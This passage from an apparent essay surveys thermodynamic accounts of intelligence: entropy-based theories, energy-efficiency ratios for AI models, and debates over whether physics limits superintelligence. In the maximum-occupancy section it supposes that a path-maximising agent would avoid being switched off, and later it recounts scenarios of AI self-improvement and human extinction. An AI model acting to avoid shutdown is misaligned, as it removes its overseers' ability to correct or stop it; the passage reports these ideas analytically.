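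In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) partly defended the work, writing that physicists often ask what would happen under invented laws and learn from the answers. He was less impressed by a video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, which claimed that its software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball's defence answers the complaint that the laws are make-believe. But if the laws are invented, the simulations only show what a system would do if someone built it to follow this rule, and are not evidence that physics pushes matter towards intelligence.

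Kappen (2013) disputes even that in *Comment*, arguing that for the systems Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated, the formula gives no force if time moves in steps. The random kicks in their simulations are equally strong everywhere, so each step adds the same uncertainty wherever the system is. The total path entropy is then the same from every starting point, and its gradient is zero. The corridor walker is subject to a force only because it has one fewer possible move at each end, whereas the walls in the simulations bounce a particle back without removing any randomness.

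If time is continuous, the path entropy becomes infinite. We can measure it only relative to a reference motion, and Kappen notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. He accepts that variables hidden from the calculation might explain the tool and string puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. If he is right, the published formula doesn't explain why their cart program balanced the pole, although a program that compares many simulated futures can learn to do so.

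### Empowerment and occupying future paths

Related theories avoid some of these problems. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will later observe:

Empowerment = max I(A; O), over all ways of choosing the actions A

I(A; O) is the mutual information between actions and later observations, the number of bits that one carries about the other. An agent facing four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, and if all the doors are locked it has none. If every door instead leads to one of the four rooms picked at random, the agent's future still has 2 bits of entropy, but its empowerment is zero because its choice makes no difference. Empowerment therefore counts only the futures that an agent controls.

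Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to occupy as many future paths as possible. At each step the agent's reward is:

α × (entropy of its choice of action) + β × (entropy of what happens next)

The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety matters, and later rewards count for less. The agent gets no reward for eating or finishing a task.

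In one simulation, an agent lived in four connected rooms, each with a little food in a corner, and died if its energy ran out. With enough food available, it visited every part of the rooms. When its energy was low, it went almost straight to the food. A second agent, which was rewarded for eating, spent most of its time near one food source, and a third, which moved at random, starved early. In another simulation, a mouse led a cat round an obstacle to reach the food behind it. The mouse that sought variety went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

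Eating and escaping were means of avoiding death, which the model treated as a state with no further actions. An agent of this kind would avoid being switched off for the same reason. Kiefer objects that this model of death is unrealistic. A decaying body can be in far more physical arrangements than a living one, so an agent that really wanted maximum entropy should find death attractive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert rely on the same fact in their measure of viability, where high entropy is a sign of death.

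Kiefer's objection works if the agent values the entropy of everything that happens, including the state of its own molecules. It fails in most of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' experiments, where the agent values only the entropy of its actions, because a corpse takes no actions. Kiefer's broader point still holds, because counting only actions requires saying where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, which brings back a boundary much like Friston's.

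### Few expected states or many possible futures

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call Friston's free energy principle "almost opposite" to their own theory. An agent that follows Friston's principle stays close to the states its model predicts, while an agent that follows theirs seeks rare actions and states. In much of life, both rules lead to the same behaviour. A bird that keeps its body temperature within a narrow range can fly, feed and nest, so keeping one quantity predictable gives it many possible futures.

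The two theories conflict once the bird is safe and fed. In the pole-balancing task, an agent built on the free energy principle kept the pole nearly upright, while the one that sought varied paths swung it from side to side through a much wider range of angles. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, a 2023 workshop paper, reports that empowerment agents also settle into a small set of movements, because they prefer unstable positions, such as the upright pole, and stay near them.

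The theories' predictions differ more sharply when the environment contains random noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms move the agent about at random. An agent that gave weight to the entropy of what happens next could get stuck there, rewarded for unpredictability it had no control over, unless it planned far enough ahead to predict that it would run short of food. An active inference agent would normally avoid the room, since pure noise offers nothing to learn or rely on. An empowerment agent would avoid it too, because its actions there make no difference.

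Kiefer thinks the opposition is exaggerated. He argues that in a fuller version of active inference, the agent also keeps its choice of plan as open as its expectations allow. He adds that the agents in the comparison could see their whole surroundings, so the active inference agent had nothing to learn by exploring. These are fair criticisms of the experiments, but they don't remove the conflict between an agent with preferred outcomes and one without, which Kiefer identifies as the main remaining difference.

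Intelligent behaviour often requires giving up options to get a particular result. Controlling the centre of a chessboard gives a player more possible moves, and the review in Technology and Society uses this to support Wissner-Gross's definition. But a player who only wanted many available moves would avoid giving checkmate, because it ends the game. Someone would have to add a reason to win, such as the prospect of more games. The free energy principle can explain the checkmate if the player's model assigns a high probability to winning, but only because someone built that probability into the model.

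### The six test cases

| | Free energy principle: keeping sensations as expected | Causal entropic forces and related theories: keeping futures open |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for one reading | No, it narrows the room's futures |
| Hurricane | Only in the sense that a rock does | No |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Partly, since food keeps it active |
| Slime mould | Yes | Partly, but it also abandons routes |
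| Lookup table | Only in the sense that a rock does | No, unless someone chose the entries to do so |
| Language-model agent | Partly, since it learned to predict text | Depends on its task |

The free energy principle excludes the hurricane only if we add Friston's requirement that a system act to avoid surprises. The storm keeps its shape, but it does nothing to stay over warm water. Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory excludes it more easily, because winds and pressure determine the storm's path regardless of how many possible futures that path leaves open.

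The slime mould in the maze keeps its options open while it fills every passage, but not after it withdraws to a few routes. Neither the slime mould nor *E. coli* calculates its future options. A bacterium that swims towards food will have more options later, but its memory of the last few seconds fully explains its swimming.

Developers train a language model by penalising it for −log of the probability it gave to the next word, which is the same quantity as the surprise in Friston's third step. The model therefore accumulates evidence for a model of text. But it doesn't do this to stay in existence, and an agent built on it acts to finish its task, whether or not it would have predicted the result. The idea that intelligence keeps options open doesn't describe such an agent any better. A user who asks it to book a flight wants it to compare the options and then buy one ticket, which means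 giving up the others.

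## Measuring intelligence in bits per joule

The free energy principle and causal entropic forces are both attempts to derive an intelligent system's behavior from entropy. A simpler way to use thermodynamics is to measure how much a system learns or achieves per joule it uses.

Researchers have proposed several such measures since 2025, mostly in preprints with one or two authors. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides a system's power use by its score on a set of tasks. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) defines one ratio for learning and another for control. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2025) divides work by information. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) compares probabilities, so its ratio does not include energy. Djordjevic wants to count only useful structure and proposes a ratio for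 how efficiently a system acquires it.

| | Numerator | Denominator | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrier | Power, in watts | Weighted score on a list of tasks | The tasks and their weights |
| Takahashi and Hayashi, learning | New bits of structure in the agent's memory | Energy used | What counts as structure, and whose energy to include |
| Takahashi and Hayashi, control | Bits of influence over later observations | Expected energy cost of the actions | How far ahead to look, how finely to measure, and the cost of doing nothing |
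| Fagan | Work done towards a goal | Information irreversibly processed | The goal, and where the agent ends |
| Chattopadhyay | Rise in the probability of rare but valid outcomes | Their probability without the system | The baseline, what is valid, and how finely to measure |
| Djordjevic | New useful bits | Work dissipated while learning them | What the bits should be useful for |

A low number is better in Perrier's ratio, and a high number is better in the others.

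### Watts per intelligence

Perrier replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite set of environments with a finite list of tasks, which makes the score possible to calculate. Suppose one system draws 200 watts and scores 0.8, while another draws 20 watts and scores 0.5. The first uses 250 watts per unit of intelligence and the second uses 40, so the lower-scoring system has the better ratio.

Landauer's limit then gives a minimum:

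watts per intelligence ≥ (F × kT ln 2) / (α × τ)

Here F is the hardware's energy use per erased bit, as a multiple of Landauer's limit, τ is the length of the test, and α is the most that one irreversible operation can add to the score. Perrier assumes that such a maximum exists, reasoning that planning means merging possible futures and overwriting memories, which are irreversible. But Charles Bennett's reversible computers could in principle avoid most erasures. Physics therefore doesn't fix α, and if α has no upper limit, the minimum can be as close to zero as we like. Perrier acknowledges that the link between intelligence and irreversibility is an assumption and that nobody knows how widely it holds.

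The sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026), is more informative because it separates the energy used for learning from the energy used to apply what was learned. It considers logical formulas that each have 100 true-or-false variables and share the same 1,024 solutions. On hardware running at a billion times Landauer's limit, a program that tries all 2^100 combinations would need about 3.6 × 10^18 joules per formula, roughly the electricity Japan uses in a year. A program that has learned the pattern in the solutions needs about 3 × 10^-9 joules. Learning the pattern from five sample solutions takes at least 2 × 10^-9 joules, so at that minimum, it saves more energy on the first formula than it uses.

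A finite table of stored answers also saves energy, but only on formulas it contains. As new formulas arrive, its average saving approaches zero. Perrier therefore doesn't count the table as capturing the problem's structure, which is close to Chollet's reason for not considering such a table intelligent.

### Learning and control per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi use the word "epiplexity" for the amount of structure in its surroundings that an agent has stored, as opposed to random detail. The amount gained in one episode of learning is:

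ΔI = I(W_after; Z | W_before)

W is the agent's internal state, and Z is a variable that describes which of the possible environments the agent is in. The formula gives the number of bits about Z that the agent has gained. Suppose a robot is in a maze with eight equally likely layouts. If it uses 6 joules exploring until it knows the layout, it gains 3 bits, so its epiplexity per joule is 0.5. Remembering the colour of the walls adds nothing unless Z includes colour.

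Landauer's limit seems to cap this ratio at about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that the cap holds only if we draw the system's boundary widely enough. Their proof uses an agent that starts with a blank memory of n zeros.

1. For each bit of Z that is 1, the agent flips the matching bit of its memory. The memory now holds a perfect copy of Z.
2. Repeating the step would undo it, so the step is reversible and erases nothing.
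3. If the agent works slowly enough, it can therefore release as little heat as we like, and its bits per joule have no upper limit.

The calculation leaves out the energy used to erase the blank memory beforehand. Once it includes that energy, or requires the agent to reuse its own memory, the cap applies again. Maxwell's demon likewise appears to produce work with no energy input only when the calculation leaves out the energy needed to clear its memory.

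Z is seldom known in real environments, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how well a model compresses text. They compare two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The larger model uses 2.98 bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word), and the smaller one uses 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 more joules, so it saves about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

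They acknowledge that this figure depends on their conventions, one of which is arbitrary. If they had used ten billion tokens of text instead of one billion, the result for the same two models would have been 1 bit per joule. The ratio is still useful for comparing models tested on the same text, which is the use they recommend.

Their measure of control is empowerment divided by the energy the actions use. If opening a door takes 10 joules, the agent with four doors and 2 bits of empowerment has 0.2 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi would usually include the power the agent draws while standing still, because otherwise an agent could appear to exert control without using energy just by waiting. They intend the ratio to describe an agent's body and surroundings rather than its controller. A robot would therefore keep its score if someone replaced its software with a useless program that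 drew the same power.

### Work and unlikely outcomes

Fagan defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work an agent produces per nat of information it irreversibly processes. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) He measures this work by comparing what happens after the agent acts with what would have happened if it had stayed passive. This excludes work that would have happened anyway, such as the work done by a landslide the agent didn't cause.

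The goal has to exclude many of an action's effects. Without it, the total would include everything the action sets off, so dropping a match in a dry forest would score very high. Even with a goal, the score depends on what the agent is connected to. An operator who makes a one-bit decision correctly may release a billion joules of useful work if the switch controls a dam, but only a few hundred if it controls a desk lamp. Fagan wants the measure to capture this leverage, since intelligent agents often get large effects from small interventions. But a mathematician who proves a theorem does almost no work on her surroundings, so she would need a very unusual goal to score well.

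Chattopadhyay's score is easier to compare with earlier definitions. We choose a set of outcomes that are valid but would rarely happen without the system. If their probability is δ without the system and p with it, the score is:

(p − δ) / δ

Validity matters because random typing also produces improbable strings, but hardly any are proofs. If a valid outcome has a baseline probability of 1 in 1,024 and the system makes it certain, the score is 1,023. Adding one and taking the base-2 logarithm gives 10 bits, which equals Yudkowsky's optimization power for hitting a target with that baseline probability.

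Chattopadhyay argues that a system must simulate its own future actions accurately to get a high score. His proof assumes most of this conclusion, because it takes for granted that a system can't make an outcome more likely unless its simulation has picked out that outcome. A thermostat is a counterexample to the broader claim. If an unheated room would be at 20 degrees on one winter night in 1,000, a thermostat that keeps the room at 20 degrees every night scores 999 without simulating anything.

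Maxwell's demon scores far higher. Chattopadhyay's version picks out nitrogen molecules faster than about 600 metres per second. With 100 molecules in the box, its score is about 2 × 10^9. With a cubic millimetre of air, the score has more than 10^15 digits. The demon follows the same rule in both cases, so the difference comes from the size of the box. The scores also leave out the energy the demon needs to measure, remember and erase. Despite its name, the measure quantifies improbability, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses as optimization power.

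### A rule learner, a table and a memory full of noise

Djordjevic tests his own ratio on a case small enough to calculate exactly. In each of eight training episodes, an agent receives two random signals, each 0 or 1. One signal shows which of two actions will keep the agent going, and the other is irrelevant. A rule learner stores only the relevant signal, a table memoriser stores all four combinations of signals with the right action for each, and a noise memoriser stores only the irrelevant signal.

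Useful bits are the bits that an agent's memory carries about the relevant signal. The rule learner and the table memoriser have one each, and the noise memoriser has none. Djordjevic calculates the dissipated work by counting erased bits and assigning one Landauer unit (kT ln 2) to each. He assumes that the rule learner and the noise memoriser each erase two bits per episode, one to compare and one to update, and that the table memoriser erases a third to look up an address. Over eight episodes, the rule learner and the noise memoriser each dissipate 16 units, and the table memoriser dissipates 24.

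| | Bits stored | Useful bits | Dissipated work (Landauer units) | Efficiency | Accuracy in training | Success in varied settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 100% | 100% |
| Table memoriser | 2 | 1 | 24 | 1/24 = 0.0417 | 100% | 54% |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The last column gives results from 1,000 simulated environments with one to four irrelevant signals. The rule learner and the table memoriser were equally accurate in training, but the table memoriser often failed when the number of irrelevant signals changed.

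The example shows clearly why stored information is the wrong thing to count, since the table holds the most and the noise memoriser holds as much as the rule learner. The efficiency figures are weaker evidence. The gap between 0.0625 and 0.0417 comes entirely from an assumed third erasure. Training for 16 episodes instead of eight would halve both figures without teaching the agents anything more. An agent that has finished learning gains no new bits, so its efficiency is zero. Djordjevic accepts this because he means the ratio to measure learning, not intelligence as a whole.

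Physics also can't determine which information is useful. Suppose we change the task so that a previously irrelevant signal now determines the right action. The noise memoriser's efficiency becomes 0.0625 and the rule learner's falls to zero, even though the bits in their memories, the heat they produce and everything else a physicist could measure inside them are unchanged. Djordjevic acknowledges that his framework takes the goal as an input and doesn't derive it.

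The table memoriser still scores 0.0417 after the change, because it stored both signals. If the two tasks were equally likely, its average efficiency would be 0.0417 and the rule learner's would be 0.031. Whether the extra bit is wasted depends on which goals the agent may have to pursue, much as Legg and Hutter's ranking depends on how we weight environments.

### Measurements of real models

Engineers use simpler ratios. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) divided the accuracy of a model's answers by the average power its chip drew while answering. The study tested more than 20 models, most of them small enough to run on a personal computer, on about a million chat and reasoning questions. The best pairing of model and chip from 2023 answered 23% of the questions successfully, and the best from 2025 answered 71%. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, with better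 models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

A watt is a rate of energy use, so accuracy per watt is the same whether an answer takes a second or an hour. Accuracy per joule accounts for the time taken. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per joule improved 18-fold, because newer chips also finished sooner.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested 86 downloadable models released between July 2024 and August 2026. The energy used per point of test score differed between models by a factor of 27 to 114, depending on the hardware, and showed no clear trend with release date.

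The two results are compatible because Saad-Falcon and colleagues tracked each year's best pairing of model and chip, while Yang and Armour compared all their models on fixed hardware. The best energy per point in Yang and Armour's data improved by a factor of 5 to 32 over the oldest models, but many new models are wasteful. With reasoning switched on, one version of IBM's Granite used 27 times as much energy as a version of Google's Gemma that didn't reason, and scored two points lower.

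Efficiency also depends on how a company runs a model. Chips waste less energy when they serve many requests at once. In Yang and Armour's tests of seven set-ups, serving one request at a time took on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as serving many together. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured efficiency one request at a time, which suits a laptop but not a busy data centre.

### Brain and machine

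A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Perrier describes it as orders of magnitude more efficient than AI, as do Takahashi and Hayashi. They may be right, but the size of the gap depends on assumptions about what the brain produces.

One method counts operations. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10^12 FLOP per joule as typical of machines in 2026 and estimates that the brain is about 30 to 3,000 times as efficient. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, gives a factor of 50. But his main method gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, which would make the brain anywhere from half as efficient as a machine to 5,000 times as efficient.

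Comparing finished work can reverse the result. A person who takes an hour to write 1,000 words uses about 72,000 joules of brain energy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a mid-range figure of 0.0005 watt-hours, or 1.8 joules, per token. A model that writes 1,000 words in 1,300 tokens therefore uses about 2,300 joules, about a thirtieth of what the person uses. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about 92,000 joules, more than the person. This comparison assumes the two texts are equally good and leaves out the other 80 watts a resting body needs.

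It also leaves out training. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10^13 joules, as much as 800 brains use in 20 years. A company can then run millions of copies of the trained model, while each child has to learn from scratch. Training may use far more or far less energy per user than an education does, depending on how many people share the model.

### A wasteful system can still win

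Any ratio of intelligence to energy can be high for a system that performs badly, as long as the system uses little enough energy. A device that picks answers at random on a ten-option multiple-choice test gets 10% of the questions right on average. If it draws a thousandth of a watt, its accuracy per watt is 100, more than 20,000 times the best figure that Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported for 2025.

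Yang and Armour don't use such a ratio as their main result, because it can favour systems that use little energy but perform poorly. They plot score and energy separately and look for models that no other model beats on both. Switching on reasoning multiplied a model's energy use by about 3.7 and raised its score by a median of only 4.5 points. But the highest score on each of their three main machines came from a model that was reasoning, so someone who needed the best available answer would choose reasoning despite the extra energy.

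Most researchers who propose these ratios would accept the objection. Takahashi and Hayashi offer theirs as a way to report efficiency, not as a universal score for intelligence. Djordjevic measures capability separately, as the share of environments in which a system succeeds. The objection applies more strongly to Fagan, who defines intelligence as the efficiency itself. Suppose one agent does a million joules of goal-directed work using a million nats, and another does ten joules using one nat. By Fagan's definition, the second agent is ten times as intelligent, though it has done only 1/100,000 as much work.

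For judging danger, achievement matters more than efficiency. A person can't raise the brain's 20 watts to 20,000 when a problem is hard, but a company can add chips. A 7-megawatt data centre draws as much power as 350,000 brains. If its machines were 1,000 times less efficient than people, it could still do the work of 350 people, provided the work could be divided.

Efficiency limits capability when energy is scarce. Solving one of Perrier's formulas without having learned the pattern would take as much electricity as Japan uses in a year, so in practice only a program that has learned it can solve them. Smaller gains in efficiency also matter, because they make a given level of ability available to more people. According to *Photons = Tokens*, total energy use has risen even as energy per token has fallen, because cheaper tokens made new uses worthwhile. A tenfold gain in efficiency lets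 a data centre run ten times as many copies of an agent, but a company can also run that many by building ten times as many data centres.

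## Do the laws of physics rule out superintelligence or make it inevitable?

Some writers apply thermodynamics to superintelligence rather than to the efficiency of today's machines, and they reach opposite conclusions. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks the promise of superintelligence is as silly as that of perpetual motion. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, think the universe favours whatever uses the most energy, and therefore favours superintelligence.

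### The perpetual-motion argument

In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, a November 2025 blog post, Lawrence imagines that in 1925, with cars already changing society, every large manufacturer is investing in a car that needs no fuel. He wonders whether the billions now going into superintelligence are the modern equivalent. He gave a longer version of the argument at a memorial meeting in March 2026, and it is written up as *Information, Energy and Intelligence*. The argument has five steps.

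1. Processing information costs energy, because erasing a bit releases heat.
2. Every system has limited energy, storage and data.
3. So every system's intelligence has an upper limit.
4. Superintelligence would have no upper limit.
5. So superintelligence is impossible.

The first step needs a small correction, since Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, not for computing as such. The third step still holds because storage and data are limited in any case. The fourth step doesn't follow, because superintelligence as usually defined doesn't require unlimited ability. Bostrom's definition requires a system to far outperform people, and Genewein and colleagues' definition requires it to outperform large groups of experts. Physical limits on intelligence don't by themselves rule out a system that meets either definition.

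Lawrence partly accepts this. In a footnote to the blog post, he says that, strictly speaking, he means investment in a "superintelligence singularity". He uses that phrase again in his slides for an October talk, *Information and Intelligence* (2026), where he asks whether such a singularity is impossible for the same reason as perpetual motion. He also expects AI to transform the world as much as the car did. In the March talk, though, he treats the two claims as one. He says self-improving AI is supposed to reach abilities that "far exceed human intelligence", objects that this violates the conservation of information, and concludes that nothing can improve itself "without limit". The conclusion is true, but it leaves open whether something could improve itself until it far exceeded us.

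The argument succeeds against a literal singularity, in which ability becomes infinite at some date. But few people who forecast an intelligence explosion expect that. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call infinite progress implausible and try to estimate where progress would stop.

The preprint *Superintelligence as Mathematical Abstraction* (2026) claims that superintelligence is mathematically coherent but "physically unrealizable", because of thermodynamics, information theory and the explosive growth in the number of possibilities. That is a fair description of AIXI, which nobody can build. The claim is much harder to defend for a system that only has to outperform people, because human brains obey the same physics. To rule out such a system, someone would have to find a physical limit on intelligence just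 above the human level.

Lawrence hopes to strengthen his own argument with a mathematical model, *The Inaccessible Game* (2025). It consists of random variables that exchange no information with anything outside. Its main rule is that the entropies of the separate variables always add up to the same total. Suppose the variables are two coins that always match. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, so the total is 2 bits, but the pair has an entropy of only 1 bit, because anyone who sees one coin knows the other. The 1-bit difference measures the correlation between them. As the correlation fades, the entropy of the pair rises to 2 bits, while the separate entropies still add up to 2.

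Lawrence uses this rule to derive a version of Landauer's limit for systems with very many variables. He says the work is unfinished and probably contains mistakes. The perpetual-motion argument doesn't really depend on this derivation, since physicists already had Landauer's limit. The model also describes a system isolated from the rest of the world. If such a system can't gain information, we can infer little from that about a data centre, which takes in electricity, data and new chips.

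### How much room is there above the brain?

Lawrence's own figures leave a lot of room. In the March talk he takes 10^15 operations per second as a low estimate for the brain, which matches Carlsmith's middle estimate, and assumes that each operation erases one bit. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so at Landauer's limit a year of this computation would need:

10^15 × 3 × 10^7 × 3 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 90 joules

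A resting person gives off 90 joules of heat in about a second. The brain runs on 20 watts, so it uses about 6 × 10^8 joules a year, nearly 7 million times as much (Lawrence rounds this to a million). He notes that the 90 joules cover only erasing bits, not gathering or moving data or the losses in any real device. He also cites an estimate that simulating a brain fully would take more than 10^18 operations per second. At 10^18, the minimum rises to 90,000 joules a year, and the brain uses about 7,000 times that. Even this higher minimum gives no reason to think that the brain is near the limit.

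Davidson and colleagues make a similar calculation for computer chips but assume more erasures, 10 per operation. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one loses at least 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. At Landauer's limit, a joule allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures, and therefore about 3 × 10^19 operations. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips in early 2025 did about 10^13 operations per joule, about 3 million times fewer. A machine at the limit could do 6 × 10^20 operations per second on the brain's 20 watts, 600,000 times the 10^15 that Lawrence assumes for a brain.

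They then ask how far effective compute could grow from each source before physical limits stop it, ignoring politics, cost and diminishing returns.

| Source of growth | Room for growth | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10^13-fold, with a range from 10^9 to 10^17 | Present methods learn far less efficiently than people do, and people are far from the best possible learners |
| Chip efficiency | About 200-fold with present technology, about 3 million-fold at Landauer's limit | 10 erasures per operation, and no reversible computing |
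| More chips, on Earth | About 300,000-fold | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power multiplies the economy's energy supply by 3,000 |
| More chips, with solar power in space | Another 10^9-fold | People or machines capture all the energy the sun gives off |

On these figures, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone could multiply effective compute by about 10^13. Better chips would raise that factor to about 10^19, and building more chips on Earth alone would raise it to 10^24.

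Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note. Their figure for chip efficiency, which comes from physics and a reasonable guess about erasures, is more solid than their figure for software, which is mostly judgement. For software, they assumed that a person uses 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime and that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29, or 100,000 times as many. They then multiplied that factor by another 10^4 to 10^12 because people spend little of their lives in focused study, because evolution searches blindly, and for similar reasons. It is hard to think of a measurement that would narrow that range.

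Heat might limit growth in the number of chips before energy supply does. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect the Earth's ability to get rid of heat to become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. They distinguish solar and wind power, which redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, from fossil and nuclear power, which add heat. The limit is real but still distant. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If human energy use rose a hundredfold on nuclear power alone, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the greenhouse gases people have added so far.

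We can't tell from this how much more intelligent the extra computation would make a system. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, using 3 million times as much computation would cut a language model's prediction error by a little over half. By the same formula, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used nearly 70 times as much computation, would cut the error by only about a fifth, yet GPT-4 was much more capable.

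### Is the brain already close to the practical limit?

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and graphics chips, makes a stronger case for limits than the perpetual-motion argument does. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argues that any practical computer needs far more energy than the minimum set by Landauer's principle, and that evolution has brought the brain to within about a factor of ten of the practical limit.

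Cannell's first reason is reliability. At room temperature, Landauer's limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles). He says this is enough only for a computer that can wait forever or accept a wrong bit half the time. About 0.1 electronvolts reduces the error rate to 1%, and he thinks reliable computing takes about 1 electronvolt.

The second reason is wiring. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit from one tile to the next always takes the same energy. This comes to about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) to move one bit one millimetre, which is close to what the wires in real chips use. At that rate, the brain's wiring would need about 1 watt.

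In his account, synapses also multiply signals in analogue form, using the size of a current to represent a number. Multiplying with 8 bits of precision takes about 100,000 charged particles. He calculates that the brain's synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt, while he estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts.

If Cannell is right, there is less room for an intelligence explosion. If the brain were a million times less efficient than a practical computer could be, engineers who matched it would still have a millionfold improvement ahead, and AI systems might achieve it quickly. But if the brain is already close to the limit, most of the possible improvement will have been made by the time machines match it. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell used this argument against one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which an AI rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more capable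 and kills everyone with microscopic machines within days or hours. He did not conclude that AI is safe. If it causes human extinction, he expects it to do so by slowly outcompeting people in the economy.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger DaemonicSigil, disputes each step. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so only Landauer's minimum has to become heat. A computer also doesn't have to multiply in analogue form. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally at less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, because a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

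In practice, the wires in chips waste a lot of energy. Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, explains why in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so engineers run the wires at the same voltage, although a wire could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy per bit rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use roughly 500,000 times as much energy as they need. Cutting the waste would take a new kind of switch, or billions of tiny voltage converters on each chip. Byrnes thinks both are possible in principle, but he isn't counting on either.

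The argument became detailed enough that a reader, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, offered a prize for checking it. One winner calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry data using about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, whereas the lowest figure from Cannell's tiles is 10. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) records that Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, had become "much more skeptical" of it.

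Cannell replied that he had meant the limits of conventional computers, which turn the energy of every bit into heat, and that hardly anyone is working on reversible ones. That is a reasonable position about engineering, but by taking it he gives up the claim that thermodynamics puts a ceiling just above the brain, because a better switch could remove a limit that comes from today's switches.

A more recent dispute also concerns engineering. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) brought together Tim Dettmers, who had argued that AGI will not happen, and Dan Fu, who had argued that it will. Dettmers thinks that the need to move data between memory and processor will limit AI progress. Fu thinks that developers leave much of their chips' performance unused. He works at Together AI, whose *Research POV* (2025) reports his view that designing software and hardware together could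 bring another tenfold gain. Their disagreement depends on what engineers can build at a reasonable price, so the second law cannot settle it.

Even if Cannell were right about efficiency, that would matter little for superintelligence. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". A machine that needed 1,000 times the brain's power to do the same thinking would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in most rich countries.

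Cannell's figures for speed support the same conclusion. He calculates that running a brain-like computer 1,000 times faster would take about 10 kilowatts, and a million times faster about 10 megawatts, enough to make a brain-sized machine hotter than the surface of the sun. But the machine could be larger. In a building 100 metres across, a signal at half the speed of light crosses in 0.7 microseconds. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, this would seem like 0.7 milliseconds, slightly less than a fast nerve signal takes to travel 10 centimetres through the brain. Sending data that far would use more power, but such a machine could do a year's thinking in about nine hours. At a million times human speed, the delay would seem like 0.7 seconds, so distance would be a problem.

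Cannell has a better case against an explosion that depends on rapid improvements in hardware. Better chips take years to design and manufacture, and if current chips are already within a factor of 10 or 100 of what engineers can achieve, AI systems can't improve them a millionfold in a week. But his estimate of the brain's energy use has little bearing on software, and by Roodman and Bye's figures, most of the recent fall in the price of AI did not come from cheaper computing. Byrnes thought Cannell was wrong about wires, but also that the question made no direct difference to the danger from AI.

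### Black holes

The most extreme limit comes from gravity. Dan Roberts, a physicist who was then at MIT and the investment firm Sequoia Capital, points out in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that anyone who kept adding chips to a computer would eventually create a black hole. An object becomes a black hole when its mass is large enough compared with its radius. The mass of a pile of identical servers grows in proportion to their number, but its radius grows only with the cube root of their number, so a big enough pile would become a black hole. Roberts calculates that this would take about 10^37 GPUs.

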